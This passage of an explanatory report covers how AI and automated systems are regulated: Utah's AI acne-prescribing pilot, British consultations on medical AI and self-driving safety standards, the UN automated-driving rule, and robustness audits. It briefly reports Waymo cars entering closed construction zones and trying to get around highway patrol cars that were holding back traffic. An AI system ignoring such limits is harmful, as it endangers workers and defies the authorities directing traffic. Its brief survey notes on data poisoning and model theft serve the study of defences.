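The main argument for going ahead is access. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla charges about $5 a month plus the medicine. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cites long waits and a shortage of health workers, and Nolla's medical adviser argues that dermatologists could spend the time on skin cancer instead. Much of that saving would disappear if physicians had to approve every prescription indefinitely. Waiting does less harm with acne than with many of the conditions in NOHARM, which weakens the argument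 from access, but a wrong prescription also does less harm.

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, even when no physician has seen it. The company must also have insurance or its own funds to cover harm caused by the AI. Patients can therefore identify someone to hold responsible, but the physician may be answering for a decision made by someone else's software.

### The British call for evidence

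Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asked the public who should be responsible for medical AI and how to monitor it after its release. The call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. The results appeared in June 2026 as the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). About two thirds of the responses came from individuals, mostly patients, members of the public and health professionals, and the rest came from organisations, including hospitals, charities and AI companies.

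HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents overall thought the current rules insufficient to ensure safety and performance. The groups largely agreed about monitoring after release, with between 61% and 68% of each considering the rules insufficient. Many respondents argued that a single approval cannot be enough for software that changes, and wanted continuous checks on its performance in real clinics.

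They were less clear about how to do this. Some proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports about medicines and medical devices, already covers AI that counts as a medical device, but some health professionals didn't know this. Others said that staff underreport incidents of every kind because they are too busy. Reporting would also work poorly for omissions, because a doctor who doesn't know that the software left out a test can't report it.

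Continuous monitoring also requires patient data, which many patients did not want companies to have. Among patients and the public, 82% thought the current data rules were insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents. A regulator could ask hospitals to do the monitoring themselves and share only the results, but that would add to the work of staff who are already too busy to report incidents.

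Respondents disagreed most sharply over whether the rules are too strict or too loose. Among patients and the public, 77% found them too loose, while 65% of industry respondents found them restrictive. Among health professionals, 52% found them too loose and 37% restrictive, but among the organisations that employ many of them, the split was 38% to 48%. Professionals may be thinking of individual patients and managers of waiting lists, though the published results don't give the reasons.

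Most respondents wanted the manufacturer, the hospital and the clinician to share responsibility, but they disagreed about who should be liable when a patient is harmed. Some chose the clinician, who makes the final decision. Others chose the hospital that installed the system, or the manufacturer, which has to keep it working. Three quarters of patients and the public considered existing liability law unfit for AI, as did about half of health professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the law only had gaps.

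The MHRA suggested that respondents consider two situations, in which a clinician either wrongly overrules the AI or follows it when it is wrong. Clinicians who are liable only for wrongly overruling the AI have a reason to follow it even when they doubt it. If they are liable only for following its mistakes, they have a reason to ignore it, and the patient loses the benefit of good advice. NOHARM suggests a third situation, in which the AI and the clinician both overlook the same vital test.

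The respondents were self-selected, and nobody asked them what rate of harm they would accept, so the results give a regulator priorities but no thresholds. The commission's chair and deputy chair also note that views became more nuanced when participants in other parts of their research discussed real examples and practical trade-offs.

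## The British safety standard for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Department for Transport has gone further than the MHRA by drafting a rule based on the general expectation that self-driving vehicles should drive at least as safely as "careful and competent" human drivers.

### Three candidate standards

The phrase comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law. Between 2018 and 2020 the commissions held more than 350 meetings and analysed more than 400 written responses. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft rule, they considered three standards for a self-driving vehicle:

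- It is as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- It is as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.
- It is safer overall than the average human driver.

Official collision statistics come closest to measuring the average driver. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a vehicle could beat it and still drive worse than most sober, attentive people. A standard of causing no accidents means little unless it specifies a distance, because many ordinary drivers go for years without causing one. Nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash.

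The people the commissions consulted all agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. In January 2022 the commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to another consultation supported and 39% opposed. The UK government found that no opponents thought this standard was too strict. Some had understood it to be weaker than ministers intended, and others wanted a stricter one.

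Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before it can be authorised. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The transport secretary must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

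The Act therefore allows ministers to choose a higher standard than careful and competent driving. But the department first had to find out what people understood by the phrase.

### Eighty responses

The Department for Transport asked for evidence between 10 June and 1 September 2025. It received 80 responses, from 15 individuals and 65 organisations, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which has the same main title as the consultation paper.

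| Type of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional organisations | 10 |
| Insurers | 9 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Vehicle manufacturers and technology developers | 7 |
| Legal organisations | 5 |
| Local government | 4 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Emergency services and police | 2 |
| Other public sector | 2 |
| Highway authorities | 1 |
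| Others | 3 |
| Academia, disability groups, local representative groups, vehicle supply chain | 0 |

Several respondents doubted that a self-driving vehicle would recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. No organisation representing disabled people took part to explain what evidence would satisfy them, which is a serious gap. Respondents recommended a dozen experts by name, most of them at universities. One of them, Nick Reed, later co-wrote the department's research on public opinion.

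When asked what "careful and competent" driving is, most respondents described behaviour, such as braking smoothly, anticipating hazards and obeying the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road. One suggestion that was easier to test was that a vehicle should react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. A car at 30 mph travels about 21 metres in that time. A few respondents doubted that anyone could define the phrase, because the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving.

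The department also asked what a higher standard would involve. Respondents mentioned earlier detection of hazards, quicker reactions and better behaviour in bad weather, but many of their answers resembled the descriptions of careful and competent driving. The government later used this overlap to argue against a higher standard. The overlap does show that people find it hard to describe driving that is better than careful and competent. It is weak evidence that a higher standard would be meaningless, though, because someone can demand half as many collisions without describing any manoeuvres.

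### What 84 members of the public thought

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes how 84 people discussed road safety, questioned an expert and judged various driving situations.

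Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people surveyed (38%) considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Afterwards, 61 of 84 (73%) did. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

The researchers showed participants a graph that ran from dangerous driving, through the average driver, to careful and competent driving. Participants accepted "careful and competent" as the benchmark only once they understood that it was above average. They disagreed widely when left to interpret the phrase themselves. One non-driver in Stirling thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the phrase should mean the top 5%.

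The researchers recommended telling the public that the benchmark equals the standard of only the very best drivers, but the consultation paper describes it as higher than average. The participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the government is proposing.

Answers also varied with where people lived and how they travelled. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers were careful and competent. Rural drivers wanted a vehicle to cope with farm machinery and reverse along single-track lanes. Some worried that a vehicle which followed the Highway Code rigidly would frustrate the people behind it and provoke dangerous overtaking or other unsafe behaviour.

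After the workshops, the researchers asked participants which evidence of safety they would trust most. Of the 84 participants, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world figures on collisions and injuries. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, although the law requires that comparison. Participants openly distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

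Participants usually described good driving in terms of behaviour and knew little about collision rates, but they also saw the value of casualty figures. The researchers concluded that the rules may need measures of both behaviour and outcomes.

### From a phrase to ten principles

The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the minimum standard as "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers". To describe this standard, the department sorted the behaviours people had mentioned into five themes and wrote at least one principle for each. It then added principles that apply only to automated vehicles. The table groups the ten principles by the theme or purpose they fit best.

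| Theme or purpose | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks |
| Vehicle control | 2. Maintain control at all times, even during unexpected events |
| Hazards | 3. Predict and detect hazards, and respond to them proactively |
| Road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Other road users | 5. Behave predictably<br>7. Interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk<br>8. Interact safely with the emergency services |
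| Improving road safety | 6. Make the roads safer for all |
| Specific to automated vehicles | 9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design<br>10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle operates |

These principles apply to the whole vehicle, within the conditions it was designed for. They are more specific than "careful and competent", but they are not acceptance criteria because they contain no measures, thresholds or required levels of confidence. Principle 3, for example, calls for "timely" action, which could mean within 1.6 seconds or within half a second.

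Principle 10 comes closest to defining a careful and competent driver. If a developer compares a vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the rules. American results would therefore need careful adjustment to support an application in Britain.

Principle 6 is ambiguous about who must benefit. The department wants no group of road users to become less safe to improve average safety, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A developer could argue that a small increase in risk to motorcyclists is proportionate if many more pedestrians survive.

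The department left it to other parts of the regulations to cover cyber security, software updates and the ability to explain a vehicle's decisions. The statement also doesn't cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person.

### Testing a vehicle as an examiner would

Officials need a more detailed method to apply the principles. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked on one with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles. They adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for self-driving vehicles.

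Officials will first use the framework to assess vehicles for commercial pilots without a safety driver. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*, they will also assess cyber security, software updates and how the operator manages the service. The department expects the framework to help with full authorisation later.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for systems that keep a car in its lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This is much clearer than the British phrase because RDW can identify such people and compare a car's driving with the standard they have to meet. That standard is also well above the average driver's.

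However, a test drive reveals only frequent errors. The DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a test in which prospective British driving examiners drive for about 45 minutes, carry out one reversing manoeuvre and spend about five minutes explaining what they see and how they are prioritising risks. A self-driving car that made a serious error in one of every 20 drives of that length, or about once in 15 hours, would have a 95% chance of completing a single drive without a serious error.

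A short test works better for people than for software because an examiner can assume that someone who anticipates hazards well on one road will also do so on another. The spoken commentary gives the examiner more evidence of how the person thinks. Software may handle every junction on the route perfectly and then misread an unusual sign. Some respondents to the call for evidence similarly warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

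Officials can reduce this problem by combining road tests with simulations and track tests, as the department plans to do. They would still have to decide which situations to include and how many of them a vehicle may fail.

The approach also rests on the Department for Transport's untested belief that vehicles that show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible if the tests cover the situations in which people get hurt, but the consultation paper provides no data linking the chosen behaviours to collisions.

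### Why the government refused a number

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as requiring self-driving vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match a certain percentage of the safest drivers. The department rejected this mainly because there is too little data, the benchmarks are weak and the results would arrive too late.

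The lack of data is a good reason not to require a number before authorisation. By the rule of three, to show that they are no worse than careful drivers, the vehicles would have to cover the distance in which careful drivers have three serious collisions without having one themselves. If they do have collisions, they would have to drive much further. At half the collision rate of careful drivers, they would need to cover the distance in which careful drivers have about 20 collisions to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are safer. If their rate is only 20% lower, that figure rises to about 140. Small British pilots could not provide this much evidence.

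The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, to show that current vehicles outperform the average driver. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A British fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about 14 months. Insurance claims provide evidence even sooner because they are more common than serious injuries. In another study the department cites, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

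The benchmark is a harder problem. Collision rates vary between types of road, and official statistics miss some collisions. Some police forces have also had trouble recording collisions, though the department says this is unlikely to have much effect on national trends. The bigger difficulty is that the statistics cover all drivers, while the standard is based on careful and competent ones. If careful and competent drivers have 40% fewer collisions than average, a vehicle with 30% fewer would fail the standard, but nobody could tell without knowing the 40% figure.

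But the department will need a benchmark even if it leaves the number out of the statement, because every year it will have to assess whether the authorised vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

Collision figures are available only after vehicles are on the road, so a regulator could authorise a small fleet and let it grow only if its results met a limit set in advance. Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions works similarly.

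The department's reasons justify authorising the first vehicles without a numerical test, but they are much weaker grounds for omitting a number from the annual review. Without a number, ministers could describe a wide range of results as consistent with the principles.

### The UN regulation

The government's other main reason for choosing "equivalent to" is that a new UN regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase. The department argues that a higher British standard could impose extra requirements on developers, slow authorisation and delay the road safety benefits.

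The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026). An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the system's life and submit a safety case, supported by simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. They must also monitor the system's performance after release, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

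The regulation relies more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

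The UN phrase has no single meaning either. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for the official guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do. Manufacturers may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, with no presumption that any approach is better.

A reference driver can be a mathematical model of how a person reacts in an emergency. If the modelled driver could have avoided a collision, the vehicle should avoid it too. This gives each test a clear criterion, but some models do nothing until they identify a danger and then brake fully. A careful driver might have slowed down beside a row of parked vans before any child appeared. A behaviour-based approach can reward this kind of anticipation, but it makes it harder to say when a vehicle has failed.

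British officials had some influence on this guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal, dated 31 May, to include behaviour-based approaches. Britain published its own behaviour-based draft less than three weeks later.

International alignment is a good reason for Britain to use the same phrase as the UN standard and accept the same evidence, since developers would otherwise have to prove similar things twice. It is a weaker reason for choosing a particular level of safety, because the UN standard is a minimum and manufacturers may interpret it differently.

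### What developers, critics and insurers want

In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade body techUK welcomed the "careful and competent" standard and the decision to base the principles on behaviour instead of numerical targets. It also asked for more guidance, international alignment and flexible application of the principles, so that officials judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

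In its response to the call for evidence, techUK (2025) argued that no single metric would suit every vehicle and setting, and that manufacturers should choose suitable measures and justify them in their safety cases. When regulators compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers, it wanted them to focus on collisions and injuries and give less weight to events that are open to interpretation.

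Several other industry respondents opposed including near misses in the annual report. Their objection had some merit, because there are no comparable records of human drivers' near misses. But without a collision target or near-miss data, regulators would depend heavily on the manufacturer's own safety case, and the workshop participants distrusted manufacturers' safety claims.

Critics of the draft standard want self-driving vehicles to do better than careful human drivers. Some respondents thought that matching people would mean accepting the present number of deaths. Others expected more of vehicles because they can look in every direction and never get tired. The law firm DWF says in *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025) that the aim should be to reduce deaths and serious injuries and eventually eliminate them. DWF also wants software updates that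 owners cannot refuse.

Some workshop participants wanted firmer wording. One driver in Leicester asked for "exceptionally careful and competent", and a rural driver preferred "safe" to "careful" because it seemed easier to measure. Changing "careful" to "safe" would probably achieve little by itself, because someone would still have to decide how safe a vehicle must be.

Developers reply that a stricter standard would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose vehicles that meet the proposed standard would prevent 40 collisions a year, and vehicles that meet a stricter one would prevent 60 but arrive two years later. The total prevented under the stricter standard would not catch up until six years after the first vehicles arrived. If those earlier vehicles improved in the meantime, catching up would take longer or might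 never happen. The comparison changes if a serious early accident destroys public support, and some respondents thought people would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were significantly safer than human drivers. As with the Copenhagen radiology staff, people may forgive a machine less readily than a person.

Nine of the 65 organisations that responded were insurers. The Department for Transport doesn't list their answers separately, but respondents who commented on insurance asked for a clear definition of acceptable risk and for assurance that vehicles meet the safety requirements. Several wanted insurers to have incident data so that they could handle claims fairly. One said a lack of data was partly responsible for the higher premiums on electric cars and feared the same would happen with self-driving cars. The draft principles don't cover any of this because the department considers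 it a matter for other parts of the regulations.

### Good averages and bad behaviour

An American proposal sets much stricter requirements for outcomes. Self-driving vehicles would have to be ten times safer than human drivers overall and at least as safe as them in every operating condition, so excellent driving in sunshine could not make up for dangerous driving in fog.

Demonstrating a death rate ten times lower than the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. A developer would also need separate evidence for each driving condition, such as fog, snow and night, but could make the task easier by defining the conditions broadly. The US regulator NHTSA is planning behavioural tests, which are closer to the British approach and need far less driving.

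Waymo's recent record shows why a regulator needs to look at both behaviour and outcomes. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By this measure, the cars were about five and a half times as safe as those drivers, short of the proposed factor of ten.

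On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incidents did not add to its count of injury crashes. They would still count against a vehicle under the British draft, which requires vehicles to obey temporary restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services.

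Because California judged how the cars behaved, it could act before one hit a construction worker. An average over 270 million miles is also a poor measure of safety in rare situations such as freeway closures. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 closures and drove into ten of them without hitting anyone, the company's injury rate would stay the same.

But behaviour can also mislead a regulator. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways overall, barring them could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. A regulator that looked only at the construction area would miss this risk. To weigh it, California would need Waymo's injury rate on freeways and an estimate of how likely the cars are to repeat the error and injure someone.

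Under the British draft statement, officials would judge behaviour before authorisation, and ministers would review outcomes every year. The statement does not explain what should happen if the two kinds of evidence conflict, for instance if a fleet with very few injuries repeatedly ignores road closures.

### Where the rules stand

Neither the British statement nor the UN regulation is in force yet. The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and in October techUK reported that the department would now analyse the responses. According to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ministers plan to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, and Parliament must approve it. The department expects the wider regulations to be ready in the second half of that year.

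The UN regulation, adopted in June, can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after its adoption.

The department still has to consult on the authorisation process, including what evidence developers must supply. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider regulations around the turn of the year.

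## AI developers and auditors: what a robustness audit must cover

British officials still have to decide what evidence the developer of a self-driving vehicle must supply. The same question is open for every high-risk system under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently. If a provider falls short, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act gives no figure for "appropriate", and the technical standards that should supply the details are unfinished. The EU has also delayed the article's start date.

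The purpose of a robustness audit is to judge whether a particular system is robust enough. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit from a test. A tester measures how a system behaves under certain conditions, while an auditor judges whether the test results, records and other evidence support a specific claim about the system. The team listed what a robustness audit must cover and asked 128 practitioners to rate the list.

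### Turning "appropriate" into a claim

Owotogbe and colleagues want every audit to start from a claim that specifies the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the acceptance criterion. Their example is an image classifier that must stay above a minimum accuracy when its images contain a specified amount of random noise. They give no figures, so the figures below are made up.

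Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for broken wrists in X-rays. A robustness audit might test the claim that version 2 finds at least 90% of fractures in images as noisy as those from the hospital's oldest scanner, and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy wrists.

The auditor adds that much noise to 400 X-rays of broken wrists, and the software finds 372 of the fractures, or 93%. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, so the software passes this half of the claim. If it had found 93 fractures out of 100, it would have failed at the same level of confidence, because the true rate could be as low as about 87%.

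A pass doesn't show how the system will handle blurred images or deliberate attacks, or how version 3 will perform. The result may not even hold for version 2 in daily use if the hospital's software shrinks the images before passing them on. One survey respondent made this point, writing that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

The 90% figure needs another basis. The hospital could measure how many fractures its radiologists find in the same noisy images, much as Hu and colleagues measured human tolerance of frost and blur. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies not to impose a single threshold, because acceptable performance depends on the field and the risk. That is sensible, but it lets a provider pick a limit that its product already meets, so an auditor should ask for both the limit and the reason for choosing it.

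### The 43 requirements

The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. They call these "meta-requirements" because the requirements apply to auditing methods, regardless of the AI system being audited. They sorted the requirements into 16 categories and three larger groups.

Sixteen requirements concern people and organisations. For example, an audit should state who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. It should define its terms, since engineers and lawyers may mean different things by "robustness". The organisation should decide in advance who may allow a system to keep running when a problem cannot be fully fixed.

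Another 22 concern the audit work itself, from checking the data to monitoring the system in use. Auditors should check that the test data include rare but important cases and compare results across groups of people. That comparison would have exposed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker. Auditors should also find out whether a failure comes from the model or from another part of the system, retest after a repair, and make sure logs record which version was running when something went wrong.

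The remaining five concern whether the audit is practical. It should be affordable, suit the field and the type of model, and produce documents that its readers can understand. Its tools should also have adjustable settings, because a default noise level may be unrelated to the noise the hospital's scanner produces.

None of the 43 requirements specifies how robust a system must be. An auditor could follow all of them and correctly report that a system is right 60% of the time in fog. Whether that is good enough depends on the acceptance criterion, which someone other than the auditor has to justify.

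### What the practitioners changed

In July and August 2026, the 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale, giving 5,504 ratings. They agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings and disagreed in 5.9%. The most popular requirement was using audit tools that work with the system's existing infrastructure (88%), followed by checking the quality of the data (87.5%) and documenting risks, evidence and conclusions (87%).

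Owotogbe and colleagues counted a requirement as "strongly supported" if at least 75% of respondents agreed with it and its median rating was 4 or more. Two requirements fell short. One was to decide how much to involve each group of people based on the risk, for instance by giving more say to those a failure would hurt most (72% agreed). The other was to use training methods that make the model more robust, such as training it on deliberately manipulated inputs (73%).

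The difference between these two and the rest is small. The 75% line is 96 people. The requirement about training had the agreement of 94, and independent review, which counts as strongly supported, had the agreement of 97.

Respondents' comments suggest that the training requirement did worse because it said audits should *apply* these methods, which is normally the developer's job. An auditor who improved a model would then be judging their own work. One respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final version, the auditor only assesses whether the developer's methods work.

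Standardised metrics drew the most disagreement, from 14 people, although 83% agreed with them. Several respondents wanted results they could compare across systems but did not want everyone to use the same tools. One worried that standards would hold back new ways of testing.

Respondents left 586 usable comments. The researchers used 394 of them to refine requirements and took 162 as reasons to keep them. They did not remove, merge or split any requirements. Most refinements were qualifications. Respondents wanted auditors to state what is out of scope, demand less of low-risk systems, and claim no more than their access can support. On human oversight, one warned against "rubber-stamping", and others wanted reviewers to have relevant expertise and clear rules for when to step in. Some considered dashboards optional, or insisted that they not replace a proper record of the evidence.

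Only two comments led to a new requirement, and both were about outside suppliers. The wrist software might send each X-ray to a model run by another company, which could replace that model without telling the hospital. Under the new requirement, auditors must identify such dependencies, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how a lack of access limits their conclusions. The researchers suggest using a "bill of materials", a list of the software, models and datasets that a system contains.

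This requirement came out of the survey, so nobody rated it. When the researchers went back to their 74 papers, they found support for it there too, which means their careful literature review had missed it.

### What 81% agreement is worth

Respondents can agree with every item on a ready-made list without giving anything up, and nearly everyone would like an audit to be thorough, independent, well documented and cheap. In this survey, 81% wanted continuous, automated monitoring and 80% wanted audits to be cost-effective and quick, so at least 61% wanted both. Respondents did not have to say which they would give up if the budget covered only one. They would have had to choose in a stated-choice experiment, of the kind researchers have run with patients and clinicians.

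Many respondents also had little experience. Only 42 of the 128 had worked on auditing or assessing the robustness of AI, though 73 had done robustness testing. About four in five had some experience of robustness assessment or auditing, but no more than three years, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The researchers did not compare experienced auditors' ratings with everyone else's, so the 81% may mostly reflect what people early in their careers think an audit should be.

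The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts as well. The researchers found 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, partly by searching for projects on AI robustness, and 143 replied. Deloitte, which sells audits, helped fund the research but had no role in designing it or interpreting the results.

The survey is still a useful check that the list contains nothing practitioners find absurd. The comments are better evidence than the ratings, because people had to think of an objection and write it down. The ratings cannot show that any organisation would have asked for the items on the list unprompted.

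### What practitioners raise without a list

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, speaking in each to a model developer and to someone responsible for security. All 28 considered the security of their AI important, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure it. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

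One security analyst, busy with malware and fraudulent emails, thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure, and some organisations left security to their suppliers. This makes it more striking that the audit researchers first left suppliers off their list.

When organisations were asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this was because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Six organisations chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as a sticker on a road sign, perhaps because none of the organisations made products like cars or drones.

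One engineer came close to stating a requirement. The engineer wanted to know a system's expected performance, how it could fail and the worst possible outcome, but did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing. An auditor could fairly easily turn what the engineer wanted to know into a claim by adding the type of attack and a limit.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, starting with an open question about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. Sorted by topic, the answers included 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data problems such as leaks.

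Attacks on machine learning seemed to be rare. Twenty-four respondents (17%) reported that someone had got around their AI system, but only five of their descriptions fitted such an attack. Two of those concerned image recognition in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a clearer case, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Firms that don't monitor their models may miss attacks, so the true number could be higher.

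The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach their training data. That can justify leaving an attack out of an audit, but the sabotage by labellers shows that the auditor should also ask about insiders and contractors.

Grosse and colleagues then asked people to rate a list of attacks that included one they had made up, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model. Respondents rated it clearly lower than the real attacks, though some were still very concerned about it. So people distinguish between the items on a list, but a list can also produce concern about something that doesn't exist. The audit survey had no made-up requirement, so nobody knows how much agreement one would have received.

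Many developers also consider other robustness problems more important than attacks. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to choose their five biggest challenges with models in use. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning, and 17 chose data unlike the training data. Only nine chose attacks. These practitioners were also choosing from a ready-made list, but they could pick only five items, so their answers give some indication of priorities. Nineteen of the 30 relied on user feedback to notice that a model was going wrong. For firms like these, a small audit budget would probably be better spent on monitoring and logs than on elaborate simulated attacks.

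Developers' priorities look similar when they consider all the qualities of a system. In interviews and a survey about these qualities, developers considered accuracy, reliability, integrity and security particularly important, but were split on fairness and efficiency. Few had thought about setting data requirements, yet data quality ranked second among the 43 audit requirements. People who had never written such a requirement could easily recognise its value once they saw it on a form.

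### Whether firms have caught up

The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 40% did so periodically and 24% only once, while about a third had no process for it.

British figures are less encouraging. In the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 47% of businesses using AI had no AI-specific security practices, and another 13% were unsure. Interviewers telephoned 350 businesses in seven sectors, according to Stedman of the research company IFF. A summary of another British survey by the law firm Alston & Bird puts the share with security practices for AI at only 24%, but that group includes businesses merely considering AI.

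These surveys don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show how much firms have progressed since 2020. A security assessment may also have little to do with robustness. The top concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum survey was leaked data, and a firm could check carefully for leaks without testing how its model performs on unusual inputs.

An auditor's background may also matter. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They surveyed only 12 people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits their account of earlier interviews by Mink and colleagues, in which practitioners' lack of exposure to such attacks was a key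 obstacle.

### Access against trade secrets

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Black-box access is enough to run the noise test on the wrist software. But the auditor would also need to see the training data or bring new X-rays, because the score would be inflated if the developer had trained the software on the same 400 X-rays. White-box access matters more in testing for deliberate attacks, because someone who can see inside a model can calculate which small changes are most likely to fool it. An auditor who lacks that access and finds no successful attack has weaker evidence that none exists.

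Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access to their models. Several respondents to Grosse and colleagues feared that a competitor would copy their model. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor can send the model many inputs and train a new model on the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that machine learning adopt something similar to the "transparency centers" of companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky, where outsiders can inspect source code in a secure building. This protects the code, but auditors can use only what the company provides there.

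Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state what they could not inspect and to limit their conclusions accordingly. They don't prescribe a minimum level of access. This approach is honest, but it gives a secretive developer little reason to allow more access unless customers or regulators reject the weaker conclusions.

### Robustness against accuracy and cost

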